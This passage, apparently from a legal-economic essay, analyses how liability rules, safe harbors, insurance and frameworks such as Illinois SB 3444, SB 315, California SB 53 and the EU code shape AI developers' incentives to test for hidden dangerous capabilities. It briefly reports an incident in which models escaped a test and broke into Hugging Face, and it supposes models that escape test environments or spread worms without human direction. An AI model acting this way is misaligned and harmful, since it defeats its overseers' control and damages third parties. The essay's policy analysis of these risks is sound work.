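| Rule | Expected cost to the developer if it tests | Expected cost if it skips the test | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | $3.5m | $20m | Test |
| Negligence with a duty to test | $3.5m | $20m | Test |
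| Negligence judged as if the developer knew | $3.5m | $20m | Test |
| Actual-information rule | $3.5m | $0 | Skip |
| Safe harbor silent about the test | $3.5m | $0 | Skip |
| Safe harbor requiring the test and the safeguard | $3.5m | $20m | Test |
| *Cost to society under any rule* | *$3.5m* | *$20m* | *Test* |

The safe harbor that requires the test works only if it also requires the developer to act on the result. If running the test were enough to earn immunity, the developer would pay $2 million for the test and decline to spend $30 million on the safeguard. Society would pay for the test and still face the $20 million of expected harm, which is slightly worse than having no test.

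For immunity to reward testing, developers outside the harbor must also face liability they would pay to avoid. If the actual-information rule applies there, an untested developer already owes nothing and has no reason to spend $3.5 million to qualify for immunity. Current American law may not meet this condition, because negligence claims against AI developers are still so uncertain.

### If the test can miss

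The example so far has assumed that the test is never wrong. Suppose instead that it finds the capability only half the time when it is present, perhaps because the testers allowed too few attempts. Society's expected cost rises to $12.75 million: $2 million for the test, $0.75 million for safeguards, and $10 million for the harm from capabilities the test misses.

A strictly liable developer bears all of this, so it would pay up to $9.25 million more for a test that never missed. For a developer that only has to satisfy a duty to test, the weak test costs $2.75 million on average and the perfect test $3.5 million, because the developer buys fewer safeguards with the weak test. If the court can't tell the two tests apart, the developer does better with the weak one. A safe harbor that requires "testing" without checking its quality creates the same incentive.

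This seriously qualifies the equal rows in the table. Goeschl and Pfrommer write that this literature usually assumes laboratory testing can settle all the relevant uncertainty before release. Bajtelsmit and Thistle assume perfect information and courts that make no mistakes, though they note that noisy information would be worth less. Elicitation is seldom that reliable. When tests are unreliable, strict liability has the advantage because it gives a solvent developer a reason to improve parts of the test that no court would examine.

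A test that often misses the capability can still be worth running. This one costs $2 million and benefits society as long as it finds the capability more than about 11 percent of the time.

### If the test does not exist yet

Some capabilities would escape every existing test. Suppose that inventing and running a reliable test for one of them would cost $10 million. With the safeguard included, the expected total would be $11.5 million, which would still save society $8.5 million compared with releasing the model untested. A strictly liable developer with enough money would do the research.

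A development-risk defense removes that incentive. If the developer doesn't invent the test, it owes nothing, because nobody could have discovered the capability with the methods of the time. If it does invent the test, it pays an average of $11.5 million. In principle, the defense weakens only the incentive to develop new tests and leaves the incentive to run existing ones intact.

Research can also fail, in which case the developer has spent the money without making the harm less likely. With these figures, the project benefits society only if its chance of success is above about 54 percent. So a developer that declines to fund a project with a lower chance is not necessarily responding to a bad legal rule.

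Even strict liability may produce too little research of this kind, because once one developer has invented a test, others can use it. Suppose that four developers have similar models and that the research costs $25 million, after which each of the other three can run the test for $2 million. Together, the four would expect $80 million of harm without the test and $37 million of costs with it. But a developer acting alone would expect $26.5 million of costs if it did the research and $20 million of damages if it did not, so it would not do the research. This problem does not arise in the models in Shavell's tradition, where only the injurer learns from a test. Abolishing the development-risk defense would strengthen the incentive, but these developers would also need to share the cost of the research, or a government would have to fund it.

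Sometimes testing before release can't reveal a risk, and the only way to learn about it is to let people use the technology. Goeschl and Pfrommer model this case over two periods. If enough people use a new technology in the first period, everyone learns whether it is dangerous. Strict liability can deter so many people from using it that nobody finds out. A negligence rule can do better by setting a standard of care that discourages people who would gain little from the technology but still lets those who would gain a lot use it.

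The model is a good argument against making developers pay for every unknowable harm, but it depends on the assumption that more laboratory testing would not help or would cost too much. Its examples are genetically modified crops, whose genes may spread to a neighbor's field, and nanoparticles in personal care products. Learning about harms through use is less attractive when the first harm might cost $4 billion.

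Lee, in *Information acquisition and liability for unknowable risk*, reaches a related conclusion about harm that cannot be discovered until some consumers have suffered it. Strict liability for that harm, with damages equal to the loss, can lead a seller to test too much or too little, partly because a bad result might leak. Immunity for that harm can remove the distortion. Lee's argument covers only harm that no test could have revealed, so it does not support immunity for harm that a developer could have found with a test it could have run, or could have invented for $10 million.

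### How much liability is enough

The table compares full liability with none, but most real protections fall between the two. If the developer does nothing, the disaster has a 0.5 percent chance of happening, so a developer that would lose *L* in a disaster expects to lose 0.5 percent of *L*. It runs the test when this expected loss exceeds $3.5 million, which happens when *L* is above $700 million, or 17.5 percent of the harm.

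A dollar of lost business gives a developer as much reason to test as a dollar of liability. A developer completely immune from liability would still test if a disaster would cost it more than $700 million in lost customers, damage to its own systems or a fall in its value. Losses that large are possible for a large developer whose customers care about safety, and a safe harbor that doesn't cover the test might then have no effect on whether the developer runs it. If the disaster would do little damage to the developer's business, or if nobody could trace it to the model, the safe harbor could be decisive.

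The same threshold applies to weaker forms of protection. The $50 million damages cap mentioned earlier would reduce the developer's expected loss to $250,000, far too little to justify the test. A $1 billion cap would leave an expected loss of $5 million, which is enough. A rebuttable presumption lowers the chance that victims win. The developer would still test if victims would recover the full $4 billion a quarter of the time, but not if they would recover it only a tenth of the time.

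Limited assets have the same effect as a cap. Lawyers and economists call a company judgment-proof if it cannot pay for the full harm it might cause. Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, considers a company with assets *y*, a harm *h*, and a probability *r* that someone sues after the harm occurs. (Shavell's own letter for that probability is *q*.) The company chooses care *x* to minimize

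*x + p(x) · r · min(h, y)*

where *p(x)* is the chance of an accident. It takes too little care if its assets are smaller than the harm, or if there is any chance that no one will sue. Shavell points out that even a large firm's assets can be small compared with the harm it might do, and that victims may not sue if the harm is widely spread or hard to trace.

In the example, this means a strictly liable developer with less than $700 million in assets will not test, even though it has no defense. A developer with $2 billion will not test either if victims have only a 30 percent chance of making it pay, because its effective loss is then $600 million. A developer would pay for the research to invent the $10 million test only if it stood to lose more than $2.3 billion.

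A developer can have enough at stake to guard against dangers it knows about, but too little to look for new ones. Suppose a developer with $500 million in assets learned, at no cost, that its model had the dangerous capability. It would install the $30 million safeguard, because it would otherwise face a 10 percent chance of losing everything, an expected loss of $50 million. But it would not pay to test for the capability, because testing costs $3.5 million on average and saves it only $2.5 million. The same is true of any developer with between $300 million and $700 million to lose. How such a company handles known risks is therefore a misleading guide to how hard it searches for new ones.

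A developer below the threshold would not run the test even if a legislature abolished every safe harbor. Repealing a defense affects the decision to test only if the developer has enough assets, and a high enough chance of having to pay, to respond to the restored liability.

Poggi and Strulovici (2020), in *Liability Design with Information Acquisition*, study how to make firms investigate their products when the firms cannot pay for all the damage and are penalized only if damage occurs. They show that the penalty can depend on the evidence the firm gathered beforehand. This could lead a developer near the threshold to test, because a court could reserve the heaviest penalty for developers that had not tested. But it would not lead the $500 million developer to test, because the test would cost more than it saved even if a court took all the developer's assets for failing to test and nothing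 if it had tested and acted on the result.

A regulator can get this developer to run the test by requiring it before release, because the requirement applies whether or not the developer could pay damages later. But in Shavell's model, a regulator doesn't know how dangerous each company is, so it sets one standard for all, and under regulation alone the more dangerous companies do too little. Combining regulation with liability is usually better. All companies have to meet the standard, and those that pose greater risks go beyond it because they would have to pay for the harm. The regulator can then set a lower standard than it would if there were no liability.

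A compliance defense removes the liability that leads more dangerous companies to take more precautions than the standard requires. In Shavell's model, this is a loss unless companies' assets or the chance of a lawsuit are so low that liability didn't affect their precautions anyway. A legislature that adds a full compliance defense would therefore need to set a stricter standard than a legislature that keeps liability.

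### What insurance changes

Many companies would not pay the damages themselves. Bajtelsmit and Thistle cite research that found only thirteen cases in twenty-five years of outside directors paying out of their own pockets. Studies of medical malpractice found that physicians rarely did so either, and that victims usually recovered no more than the limit of the insurance policy.

If a developer can buy full cover for a flat premium of $20 million, the test no longer saves it money, because it pays the same premium either way and the insurer pays for the disaster. Testing would add $3.5 million to its costs. Strict liability with this kind of insurance therefore gives the developer no more reason to search than a safe harbor that doesn't mention the test.

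An insurer that can check the developer's precautions will base its price on them. It could charge $20 million for an untested model and nothing for one that has passed the test or has the safeguard, and the developer would then test to save $16.5 million. *On Liability and Insurance* (Shavell 1982) distinguishes between insurers that have information about their customers' behavior and insurers that do not. Those without it have to leave customers with part of the loss to keep them careful. In the example, the developer would need to bear more than the first $700 million itself. So insurance could weaken the incentive to search or make the insurer another party that insists on testing, depending on whether the insurer can judge the quality of a test. Courts have difficulty telling a strong elicitation effort from a weak one, and insurers would too.

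Bajtelsmit and Thistle study a less obvious effect, which appears even when insurers can observe care and charge a fair price. The injurers in their model are risk-averse, so they will pay something to avoid uncertainty. An untested developer can exchange all its uncertainty for a fixed premium. If it decides to test, its precaution and insurance costs will depend on whether the activity turns out to be safe or dangerous, an uncertainty they call classification risk. Under strict liability, risk-averse injurers without insurance always gain from free information, but those with insurance may prefer not to know.

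Classification risk seems to have little effect in the AI example. A developer that doesn't test pays a certain $20 million. If it tests, it pays $2 million with 95 percent probability and $32 million with 5 percent probability. It would prefer not to test only if it disliked that uncertainty enough to give up an average saving of $16.5 million. Classification risk would matter more if the test saved little, or if the safeguard were expensive enough to threaten the company.

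Insurers could also design policies that remove the disincentive to test. Bajtelsmit and Thistle describe a policy under which everyone pays the same premium and the insurer reimburses the extra precautions of those who find that their activity is dangerous. In the example, every developer would pay a $1.5 million premium, and the insurer would refund the $30 million cost of the safeguard to any developer whose test found the capability. Each developer would pay $3.5 million in total, including the test, whatever the result, so none would have a reason to avoid bad news. The policy works only if the insurer can confirm that the developer tested and then installed the safeguard.

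Under the actual-information rule, insurance makes no difference in the model. Developers that meet the standard owe nothing whether or not they have tested, so they have no liability to insure.

### When negligence leads to too much testing

*Private versus Socially Optimal Provision of Ex Ante Legal Advice* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1992) reaches the opposite result. It finds that people who seek advice about their liability before they act buy the right amount under strict liability and too much under negligence, provided the advice tells them what they would properly owe. The argument also applies to tests, because advice about the harm an act would cause works like a test for danger.

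A negligence rule leads people to seek too much advice because those who are careful are not liable for the harm that remains. The worked example doesn't show this effect because its safeguard removes the whole risk. Suppose the safeguard only cuts the chance of disaster from 10 percent to 2 percent, which leaves $80 million of expected harm if the capability is present. Suppose also that the court always judges the developer as if the developer had known whether the capability was present.

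Before subtracting the price of the test, the information is now worth $14.5 million to society, because it replaces $20 million in expected harm with safeguards and remaining harm that average $5.5 million. But it is still worth $18.5 million to the developer, which would otherwise expect to pay $20 million in damages and now expects to pay only $1.5 million for safeguards, while victims bear the remaining harm. The developer would therefore pay for a $16 million test, even though that test costs society more than it saves. A strictly liable developer would not, because it would also have to pay for the remaining harm.

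This result differs from the actual-information result because the two analyses treat an uninformed injurer differently. In Kaplow and Shavell's analysis, an injurer that stays uninformed risks liability it could have avoided by learning what care was due. Under the actual-information rule, an injurer can avoid liability by staying uninformed. The effect of negligence liability on AI developers' search therefore depends on whether courts judge a developer that didn't run a test by what the test would have shown.

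Models with more realistic companies can also produce too little or too much learning about a product's risks. *Uncertain product risk, information acquisition, and product liability*, by Friehe and Schulte, combines liability with a regulator that has to approve the product. In this model, a firm may learn too little if it is not fully liable, but it may also learn too much, whether its liability is full or limited.

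Excessive testing and skipping a worthwhile test need not be equally costly. With the imperfect safeguard, excessive testing can waste at most $4 million, because the developer will never pay more than $18.5 million for a test that is worth $14.5 million to society. Skipping the test when it costs $2 million loses $12.5 million. Different figures would change the comparison, but if the disaster were larger, equally unlikely and still largely preventable by the safeguard, skipping the test would be worse.

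## Defenses for following a recognized framework

In the worked example, a safe harbor that did not include a test removed the developer's incentive to run it. How much a real safe harbor reduces that incentive depends on the liability the developer would face without one, and American courts already give companies some credit for following the rules.

### The ordinary rule on compliance

In March 1928, two tugs were towing coal barges when a gale off New Jersey sank two of the barges. Radio forecasts had warned of the storm, and other tugs that heard them had taken shelter. These two had no working receivers, and most tug owners at the time did not supply them. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a federal appeals court still held the tugs' owner responsible. Judge Learned Hand wrote that a whole industry may have "unduly lagged in the adoption of new and available devices." Following industry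 custom was evidence of care, but it was not conclusive.

Courts take a similar approach to government rules. The American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars, set out the position in section 4 of its *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* (1998). A product that violates a safety regulation is defective with respect to the risks that the regulation addresses. A product that complies may still be defective, though the jury may consider its compliance. According to the Institute's commentary, a court may occasionally treat compliance as decisive if the regulation is recent, deals with the exact issue in the case, and came out of a thorough and expert process.

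Under this rule, the hospital in the worm example could concede that the developer ran every test in a recognized framework and still argue that the developer should also have run the six-week test. A safe harbor removes most or all of that argument, so the developer no longer has to consider what a jury might think of the tests the framework left out.

Ordinary negligence law does not give developers a very strong incentive to test, because claims against them are so uncertain, but skipping any test still carries some legal risk.

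### How a list changes the search

Suppose a framework lists tests for help with biological weapons and for hacking, and a developer with ten specialists has to decide how they spend their time. An extra week on the listed tests helps protect the developer's immunity, because an auditor might otherwise find them inadequate, but a week spent looking for abilities the framework doesn't list, such as sabotaging industrial equipment in some new way, earns no legal protection. Economists call this a multitasking problem, in which rewarding one part of a job draws effort away from the unrewarded parts. It is a particular problem for latent capabilities, because a list can include only the dangers people have already thought of.

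A full safe harbor also means that developers no longer have to pay for harm from risks the framework doesn't list. Weil and Arnold (2025), in *Liability and Insurance Comments*, a response to a draft California report on AI policy, compare liability to a tax on carbon emissions. A company that must pay for harm has a reason to find the cheapest ways to prevent it, including ways no regulator has considered. They warn that safe harbors based on light requirements, such as publishing information or hiring an outside verifier, would greatly reduce the incentive to do anything the rules don't expressly require. They also note that if the law removes liability, insurance premiums stop tracking risk. An insurer that will never have to pay for harm from a hidden capability has no reason to ask whether the developer looked for one.

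Lists of tests also become outdated. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, gives the example of rules that identify advanced models by features of the model, such as the computation used to train it. Many of these thresholds predated "reasoning" models, which gain much of their ability from a later stage of training, and would have missed these models. A listed test with a fixed token budget would become outdated too.

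This can happen quickly, as it did in California. The state's main law on advanced AI, Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), took effect in January 2026. By August, OpenAI's own models had escaped a test and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and OpenAI, which had opposed the law, was asking the state to strengthen it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). California officials said the break-in fell below the law's threshold for mandatory reporting, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*.

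A court applying the ordinary rule can take into account that a list is outdated, as Judge Hand did with an outdated custom. Under a full safe harbor, the developer stays protected until someone revises the list. The developer also has less reason to ask for a revision, since the new list would cost more to follow.

### Can a list raise the floor?

A list of tests might still improve matters for developers who would otherwise test very little. Some have too few assets for liability to affect them, and others may think that no plaintiff could ever prove negligence. A safe harbor does little to weaken these developers' incentive to test, and if they run the listed tests to qualify, society gains those tests and loses almost nothing.

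Small companies that could never pay the damages have the least reason to join a voluntary safe harbor. They gain very little from immunity and may decline to spend anything to get it. Immunity is worth most to a developer with large assets and a real chance of losing in court, but liability already gives such a developer a reason to look for unlisted dangers. The safe harbor therefore tends to attract developers whose search it can weaken, while the small companies whose search it could improve stay out.

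This could reverse if a company wants the certificate for other reasons, such as customers or investors insisting on it. It could also reverse if a company with substantial assets wrongly thinks its models are harmless and discovers otherwise when it runs the listed tests. But a legislature that wants to raise the minimum standard can also require the tests. Weil and Arnold make this point about disclosure and outside evaluation. They support both, but do not think they justify removing existing tort law. The best argument for offering immunity instead is that legislators may be unable to pass a strong mandate, while developers may accept demanding tests in exchange for protection.

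### Illinois Senate Bill 3444

Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (SB 3444), introduced in February 2026, is a useful test of these arguments because it is short and gives developers strong protection. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 computational operations or more than $100 million of computation. A developer that meets the bill's conditions is not liable for "critical harms," meaning the death or serious injury of at least 100 people or at least $1 billion of property damage.

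The harm must also come about because the model either caused or materially enabled the creation or use of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or acted without meaningful human intervention in a way that would be a crime if a person did it. A criminal who directs a model to build a worm is intervening, so the hospital could probably still sue. If the model spread a worm on its own and did $1 billion of damage, the developer could claim immunity.

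Under this threshold, a developer whose model did $900 million of damage would face ordinary liability, while one whose model did $1.1 billion of damage could owe nothing. The bill thus removes liability for the largest disasters, the ones that make an expensive search worthwhile.

The developer loses its immunity if it caused the harm "intentionally or recklessly." American law generally treats people as reckless if they know of a serious danger, or know facts that make it obvious, and fail to take a precaution whose burden is small compared with the danger. A developer that tests its model, finds that it can help make a weapon and releases it without safeguards has probably been reckless. If the developer had never run the test, it would probably have been only negligent, and the bill protects negligent developers.

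The clause therefore works much like the actual-information rule. It pushes developers to act on bad results, but it also leaves them worse off for having those results. Ignorance would not always protect them. A plaintiff could argue that skipping a cheap test for an obvious danger is itself reckless, and this might succeed for something as widely discussed as biological weapons. That argument would be much harder to make about an ability that nobody at the company had suspected.

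**The developer's own protocol.** To qualify, the developer must publish a safety protocol and follow it before releasing the model. The protocol must summarize the developer's tests, thresholds for serious risk, safeguards and security practices, but the bill sets no minimum for any of them. The developer must also state "whether and how" outsiders will assess the model, so it could apparently comply by writing that they won't. The protocol must include an "illustrative summary" of what the developer "may" do if a model crosses a threshold, but this doesn't commit the developer to any action.

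Because immunity depends on following the protocol, an ambitious protocol creates legal risk. A developer that promised a six-week test and stopped after four weeks could lose its protection, while a developer that never promised the test would keep it. A cautious lawyer would therefore advise developers to promise little. A developer might still do more testing than it promised, but it would gain no additional protection under the bill.

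The requirement to follow the protocol also ends at release. The protocol must describe how the developer will monitor a model it deploys itself, but immunity doesn't depend on doing the monitoring. This is a serious gap for capabilities that are discovered only after release.

The protocol has to cover tests for "reasonably foreseeable" critical harms. How much this requires depends on what a court thinks a developer should foresee. If the court asked what an expert would have expected, as the Arkansas court did with the weedkiller, developers would have some reason to keep up with research on new dangers. But the protocol only has to summarize the tests that "the developer uses," and a court might well accept any honest summary. Either way, the bill doesn't require an open-ended search for abilities that nobody has predicted.

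The waiver for similar models lets a developer skip publishing a protocol or report if it "does not reasonably foresee any material difference" in capabilities or risks between the new model and one it has already evaluated. Ball notes that developers change their models almost weekly, often only to fix small faults, and a full report on every change would waste effort. The developer has to compare the new model with one it actually evaluated, so repeated small changes can't take a model indefinitely far from the last one tested.

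But testing is often the only way to discover a material difference. A developer that runs an early check and finds a new ability loses a waiver it might have kept by not checking, and has to do all the paperwork. The word "reasonably" prevents the most blatant abuse, since a company could hardly claim to expect nothing new from a model trained with ten times the computation. It is less effective when a moderate upgrade turns out to have one dangerous new skill.

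The Illinois bill deems some developers compliant if they already have a similar protocol. One way to qualify is to agree to be bound by the safety requirements of the European Union's code of practice for AI. Another is to sign an agreement that lets a federal agency study the developer's models, helps the agency evaluate them and allows the government to publish information about models already on the market. A separate clause treats a developer as complying if it complies with another state's substantially similar framework. A developer might therefore earn immunity in Illinois by obeying California's SB 53, which gives it no immunity in California.

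The federal agreement is the part of the Illinois bill most likely to encourage search, because a developer that expects government specialists to examine its model has a reason to look first. But the protection depends on the agreement, so the developer keeps it even if the agency is short of staff and never tests the model. The European route could also help, because the European code contains real testing requirements, but the bill refers to agreeing to those requirements, not to meeting them.

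Two smaller provisions could also encourage some search. The developer must summarize its test results in a public report when it releases the model, so outsiders would notice if it had hardly tested. Its protocol must also explain how it decides that a model presents new risks and needs further assessment. A developer that took this requirement seriously would have a standing procedure for noticing latent capabilities. However, the developer writes the procedure itself and may redact both documents to protect trade secrets.

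### Support, opposition and a different law

OpenAI backed SB 3444, saying it would reduce the risk of serious harm while still letting people and businesses use the technology (Munis, 2026, *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest battleground*). It also hoped that state laws would lead to a national framework. Anthropic opposed the bill as a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability" and supported SB 3261, which would have required safety plans and made developers liable for certain harms to children.

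Two law professors were also critical. Anat Lior of Drexel University told Munis that the law typically doesn't consider the defendant's state of mind for highly dangerous activities, and that it would be very hard to prove that a developer had intended harm involving AI. Gabriel Weil, the co-author of the comments on California's draft report, called the bill's approach "pretty indefensible" because developers would get almost total protection from liability for extreme events in return for very little. Weil's opposition is unsurprising, since he has worked with legislators in New York and Rhode Island on bills that would increase developers' liability, but the text of this bill supports his complaint because it requires documents and leaves their substance almost entirely to the developer.

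The bill never reached a vote in the full Senate. The Illinois General Assembly's official record, *SB3444* (2026), shows that the Senate extended the bill's committee deadline several times and then sent it back to the Assignments Committee on May 22.

By then OpenAI had endorsed a different bill, Senate Bill 315 (SB 315), as had Anthropic. Both did so before it passed the legislature in May, according to *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models* (Zimmermann, 2026). Governor JB Pritzker signed the bill on July 6. It requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework, report serious incidents and undergo an annual outside audit, and it gives them no immunity in return. The two companies' support weakens the claim that developers will accept such requirements only in exchange for legal protection. It doesn't show that they would accept much stricter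 ones, such as a duty to carry out an open-ended search.

### Private certifiers

Dean Ball's 2025 proposal would let private organizations set safety standards for AI developers. A government commission would license several organizations, each with its own published standards, and developers could choose whether to join one and which to join. The organization would audit its developers every year. In return, a certified developer could not be sued in tort when somebody misused its model to hurt others.

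Ball gives three reasons for offering this protection. First, liability for misuse has no natural limit when the product is intelligence. Phone and power companies don't pay for crimes committed using their services, and AI will similarly underlie almost everything people do, so almost any misuse of it is foreseeable. Second, a statute would provide certainty. Without one, judges and juries with no particular expertise would write the first real standards for AI, in whatever order cases arose, and one bad ruling could set the American industry back by months. Ball also recalls the 1980s, when uncertainty about liability left vaccine makers, day-care providers and many others unable to afford or even find insurance. Third, joining is voluntary, so developers need something in return.

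The comparison with phone companies is weakest for dangerous capabilities that testing can find. A phone company can't test whether a line will help to commit fraud before connecting a customer. An AI developer can often find out before release whether its model will help build a worm, and can then restrict who uses the model or train it to refuse. Foreseeability alone doesn't make a developer negligent, because the plaintiff also has to show that a reasonable precaution was available. Ball's argument is more convincing for general abilities, such as writing clear prose, because no test could separate their safe uses from their dangerous ones.

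Developers benefit from certainty, but they don't need immunity to get it. With a high damages cap, a developer would also know the most it could lose, and it would still have a reason to search. Ball accepts that weaker protection might lead some companies not to participate.

The proposal is nevertheless much better designed to encourage search than SB 3444. Someone other than the developer would write the standards and could revise them without waiting for a legislature. The protection would not cover developers that were reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent, and gross negligence could include failing to run a test that every serious competitor runs. Developers would also remain liable for harm from their own use of a model, for example if a model escaped the company's test environment and defrauded people.

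The two plans protect developers in almost opposite cases. SB 3444 would have covered a model that acted without meaningful human intervention, while Ball would keep developers liable for a model that escaped from them. Except in cases involving weapons, SB 3444 would have left developers unprotected when a criminal directed the model, which is the case Ball most wants to protect. SB 3444 also applied only to disasters above its threshold, whereas Ball suggests a possible version that gives full protection only for smaller harms, such as those below $500 million. Above that figure, the developer would have either no protection or only a presumption that it had been careful, which victims could rebut. In the worked example, where the disaster would cost $4 billion, removing protection above $500 million would preserve the developer's full incentive to test.

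When certifiers compete, developers may choose the most lenient one. Ball would address this by letting the government revoke a negligent certifier's license, which would remove protection from every developer it certified. Even a developer with safe models would then have a reason to avoid a careless certifier. The threat is stronger if revocation also exposes developers to lawsuits over the disaster that led to it. If revocation affects only later harms, the victims of that disaster still can't sue. A government might also hesitate to strip protection from half the industry because of one company's failure.

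Annual audits may also be too slow, since Ball says models change often. Certifiers have limited reason to invent new tests, because a better test makes the certificate more meaningful but also more expensive for the customers that pay for it.

California considered a similar plan in 2025. An early version of Senate Bill 813 (SB 813), introduced by Senator Jerry McNerney, would have let the attorney general designate private "multistakeholder regulatory organizations" to certify AI models. Developers would have had an affirmative defense against claims for personal injury or property damage if their model was certified at the time of the injury. Fathom, one of the three organizations where Ball held a position, supported the bill. The legislature did not pass it that year. The early version was broader than Ball's plan in one important respect, because its defense would have applied whether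 or not a user had misused the model. It would have covered more of the harms that a developer might discover by testing its own systems.

### What the frameworks in force require

Several governments have adopted frameworks without a safe harbor. California's SB 53, New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act and Illinois's SB 315 are similar to one another. Developers can voluntarily follow the European Union's code of practice, published in 2025, to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act.

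| Framework | What the developer has to test | What it has to report | Protection in a lawsuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | Catastrophic risks, by methods set out in its own published framework | Test summaries at release; serious incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | No special defense |
| RAISE Act (New York) | Much the same | Serious incidents within 72 hours | No special defense |
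| SB 315 (Illinois) | Much the same, with an outside audit every year | Serious incidents within 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | No special defense |
| EU code of practice | Four named risks and any others it identifies, with up-to-date methods and some open-ended testing | A report on each model; serious incidents within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Helps show compliance with the AI Act, but is no defense to a claim for compensation |

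The three American laws leave the choice of tests largely to developers. They require a company to say how it assesses catastrophic risk and then to do what it said, so they share a weakness with SB 3444, which is that a company can comply more easily by promising less. A developer that publishes a demanding framework and falls short may have to pay a penalty, and a plaintiff can also cite the broken promise to a jury. Unlike SB 3444, however, these laws don't grant immunity for following a vague framework, so the hospital can still sue if the developer skips a test it never promised.

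The penalties are small by comparison. The Daily Herald's *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill* reports that the Illinois attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. A $1 million penalty would give a developer little reason to run a $2 million test. The Legal Examiner's *Illinois's New AI Law Won't Let You Sue Over AI Harm* explains that victims can't sue under SB 315 itself but can still bring ordinary claims for negligence or defective products. For a large disaster, most of the financial pressure would come from those claims.

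The annual audit in SB 315 could add something that the California and New York laws lack, depending on what auditors examine. If they only check that the developer followed its own framework, a weak framework will pass, but if they also judge whether the tests were good enough to show what the model could do, developers would have a reason to improve their elicitation. The Daily Herald reports that the law takes effect on January 1, 2028, while the Legal Examiner says that it starts in 2027 and that many parts follow in 2028.

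The European code comes closest to requiring a search for latent capabilities. It requires developers to always assess the risks of biological and similar weapons, hacking, loss of control over a model, and harmful manipulation, and to look for other risks. Evaluations must include open-ended testing for unexpected behavior, and testers must use strong elicitation methods so that they don't underestimate the model's capabilities. The code has a shortcut for models that are as safe as one already assessed, but the developer must run benchmarks and show that the new model scores no higher, which the Illinois bill's waiver would not have required.

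The code could include these requirements partly because it didn't have to specify every test. A duty to use up-to-date methods stays current longer than a list of named benchmarks, but it is harder to enforce because regulators have to judge which methods qualify. Reporting has limits too. GovAI observes that OpenAI told the EU authorities about the Hugging Face break-in, but that the EU's rules don't require an independent outside investigation.

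If a victim sues an American developer, compliance with any of these frameworks is evidence of care under the ordinary rule, but it is unlikely to be decisive. The laws meet one condition in the American Law Institute's commentary because they are recent, but a law that lets each developer choose its own tests doesn't address the exact question of whether a particular test was necessary. A developer that followed the European code closely would have a stronger argument, because it could point to a demanding standard that it did not write.

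### Federal proposals in December 2026

The Trump administration has rejected a federal liability exemption. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told a House committee in September that the "best way to guarantee safety" was to hold AI companies liable for what they build, according to FedScoop's *Treasury’s Scott Bessent says no liability exemptions for AI labs* (2026). A week later, Pringle reported in *If AI is going to destroy humanity* (2026) that, in Bessent's view, the government would not act as a "liability shield" for AI labs.

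Refusing to create a safe harbor preserves developers' reason to search only if lawsuits can succeed. *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the White House prefers lawsuits to new rules, and that experts doubt existing law covers AI agents acting outside anyone's instructions. If the experts are right, refusing a safe harbor has little effect on this kind of harm, because developers already face little liability for it.

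Some members of Congress want to fill the gap. Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft CLAIM Act in October that would make it easier for third parties to sue developers whose agents cause harm (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, have introduced a bill that goes further on hacking incidents, making developers and operators of AI agents criminally and civilly liable for them (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*). Hawley's call for new AI rules is at odds with much of the Republican Party and the White House, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026).

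Other bills could reduce liability without mentioning a safe harbor. Federal law can do so by preempting, or overriding, state law if the preemption extends to state lawsuits, as it has for the makers of some medical devices. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) covers an early version of a bill by Trahan and Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, who introduced it in July as the FRONTIER Act. Senate leaders were working on a separate plan in September. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, says the plan would create a duty of care, let the government block dangerous models, and override state AI laws, but that the negotiators had published no text.

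Two details of the Senate plan will matter most for developers' incentive to search. The first is whether "state AI laws" includes ordinary state tort claims. If it does, the bill could remove the main legal reason to look for dangers that federal rules don't mention. The second is whether the duty of care covers risks a developer should have discovered or only those it knew about. A duty limited to known risks would give developers the same reason to avoid learning about dangers as Illinois's recklessness clause does.

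Anthropic, which had opposed immunity in Illinois, wrote its own federal draft, and Politico published a leaked copy in October. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the draft would override some state laws on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. Stanciuc does not list tort claims among these subjects. Outside evaluators would register with the Commerce Department, and developers could pay them as long as the payment didn't depend on the result. The evaluators would certify themselves, and Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a research organization, warned that without licensing they would compete to offer the least demanding checks at the lowest price. Ball's plan addresses this by requiring certifiers to hold a license, which they can lose. Anthropic says it will rewrite the preemption wording,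 which it called "not precise enough."

The Future of Life Institute's model bill is nearly the opposite of SB 3444. Both cover disasters that kill at least 100 people or do at least $1 billion of damage, but the institute's bill would make developers strictly liable for them. It would also cover serious injuries to 500 people and major disruption of critical infrastructure. Developers could not use an AI model's unexpected behavior as a defense, so they would gain no legal advantage from failing to discover what the model could do. Victims would keep their existing claims for negligence and defective products.

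That would restore the incentive to look for unlisted capabilities, at least for developers that could pay the damages. The bill makes every advanced-AI developer involved in producing a model responsible for the full damages, which helps victims when one developer is much richer than the others. The rule is weaker for developers that let anyone download a model, who would be strictly liable for harm from later uses and modified versions only if the harm was reasonably foreseeable, and only for five years after release. Liability for these models would again depend on what the developer should have foreseen, which would restore some of the advantage of not having looked.

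## Defenses for risks that could not have been discovered

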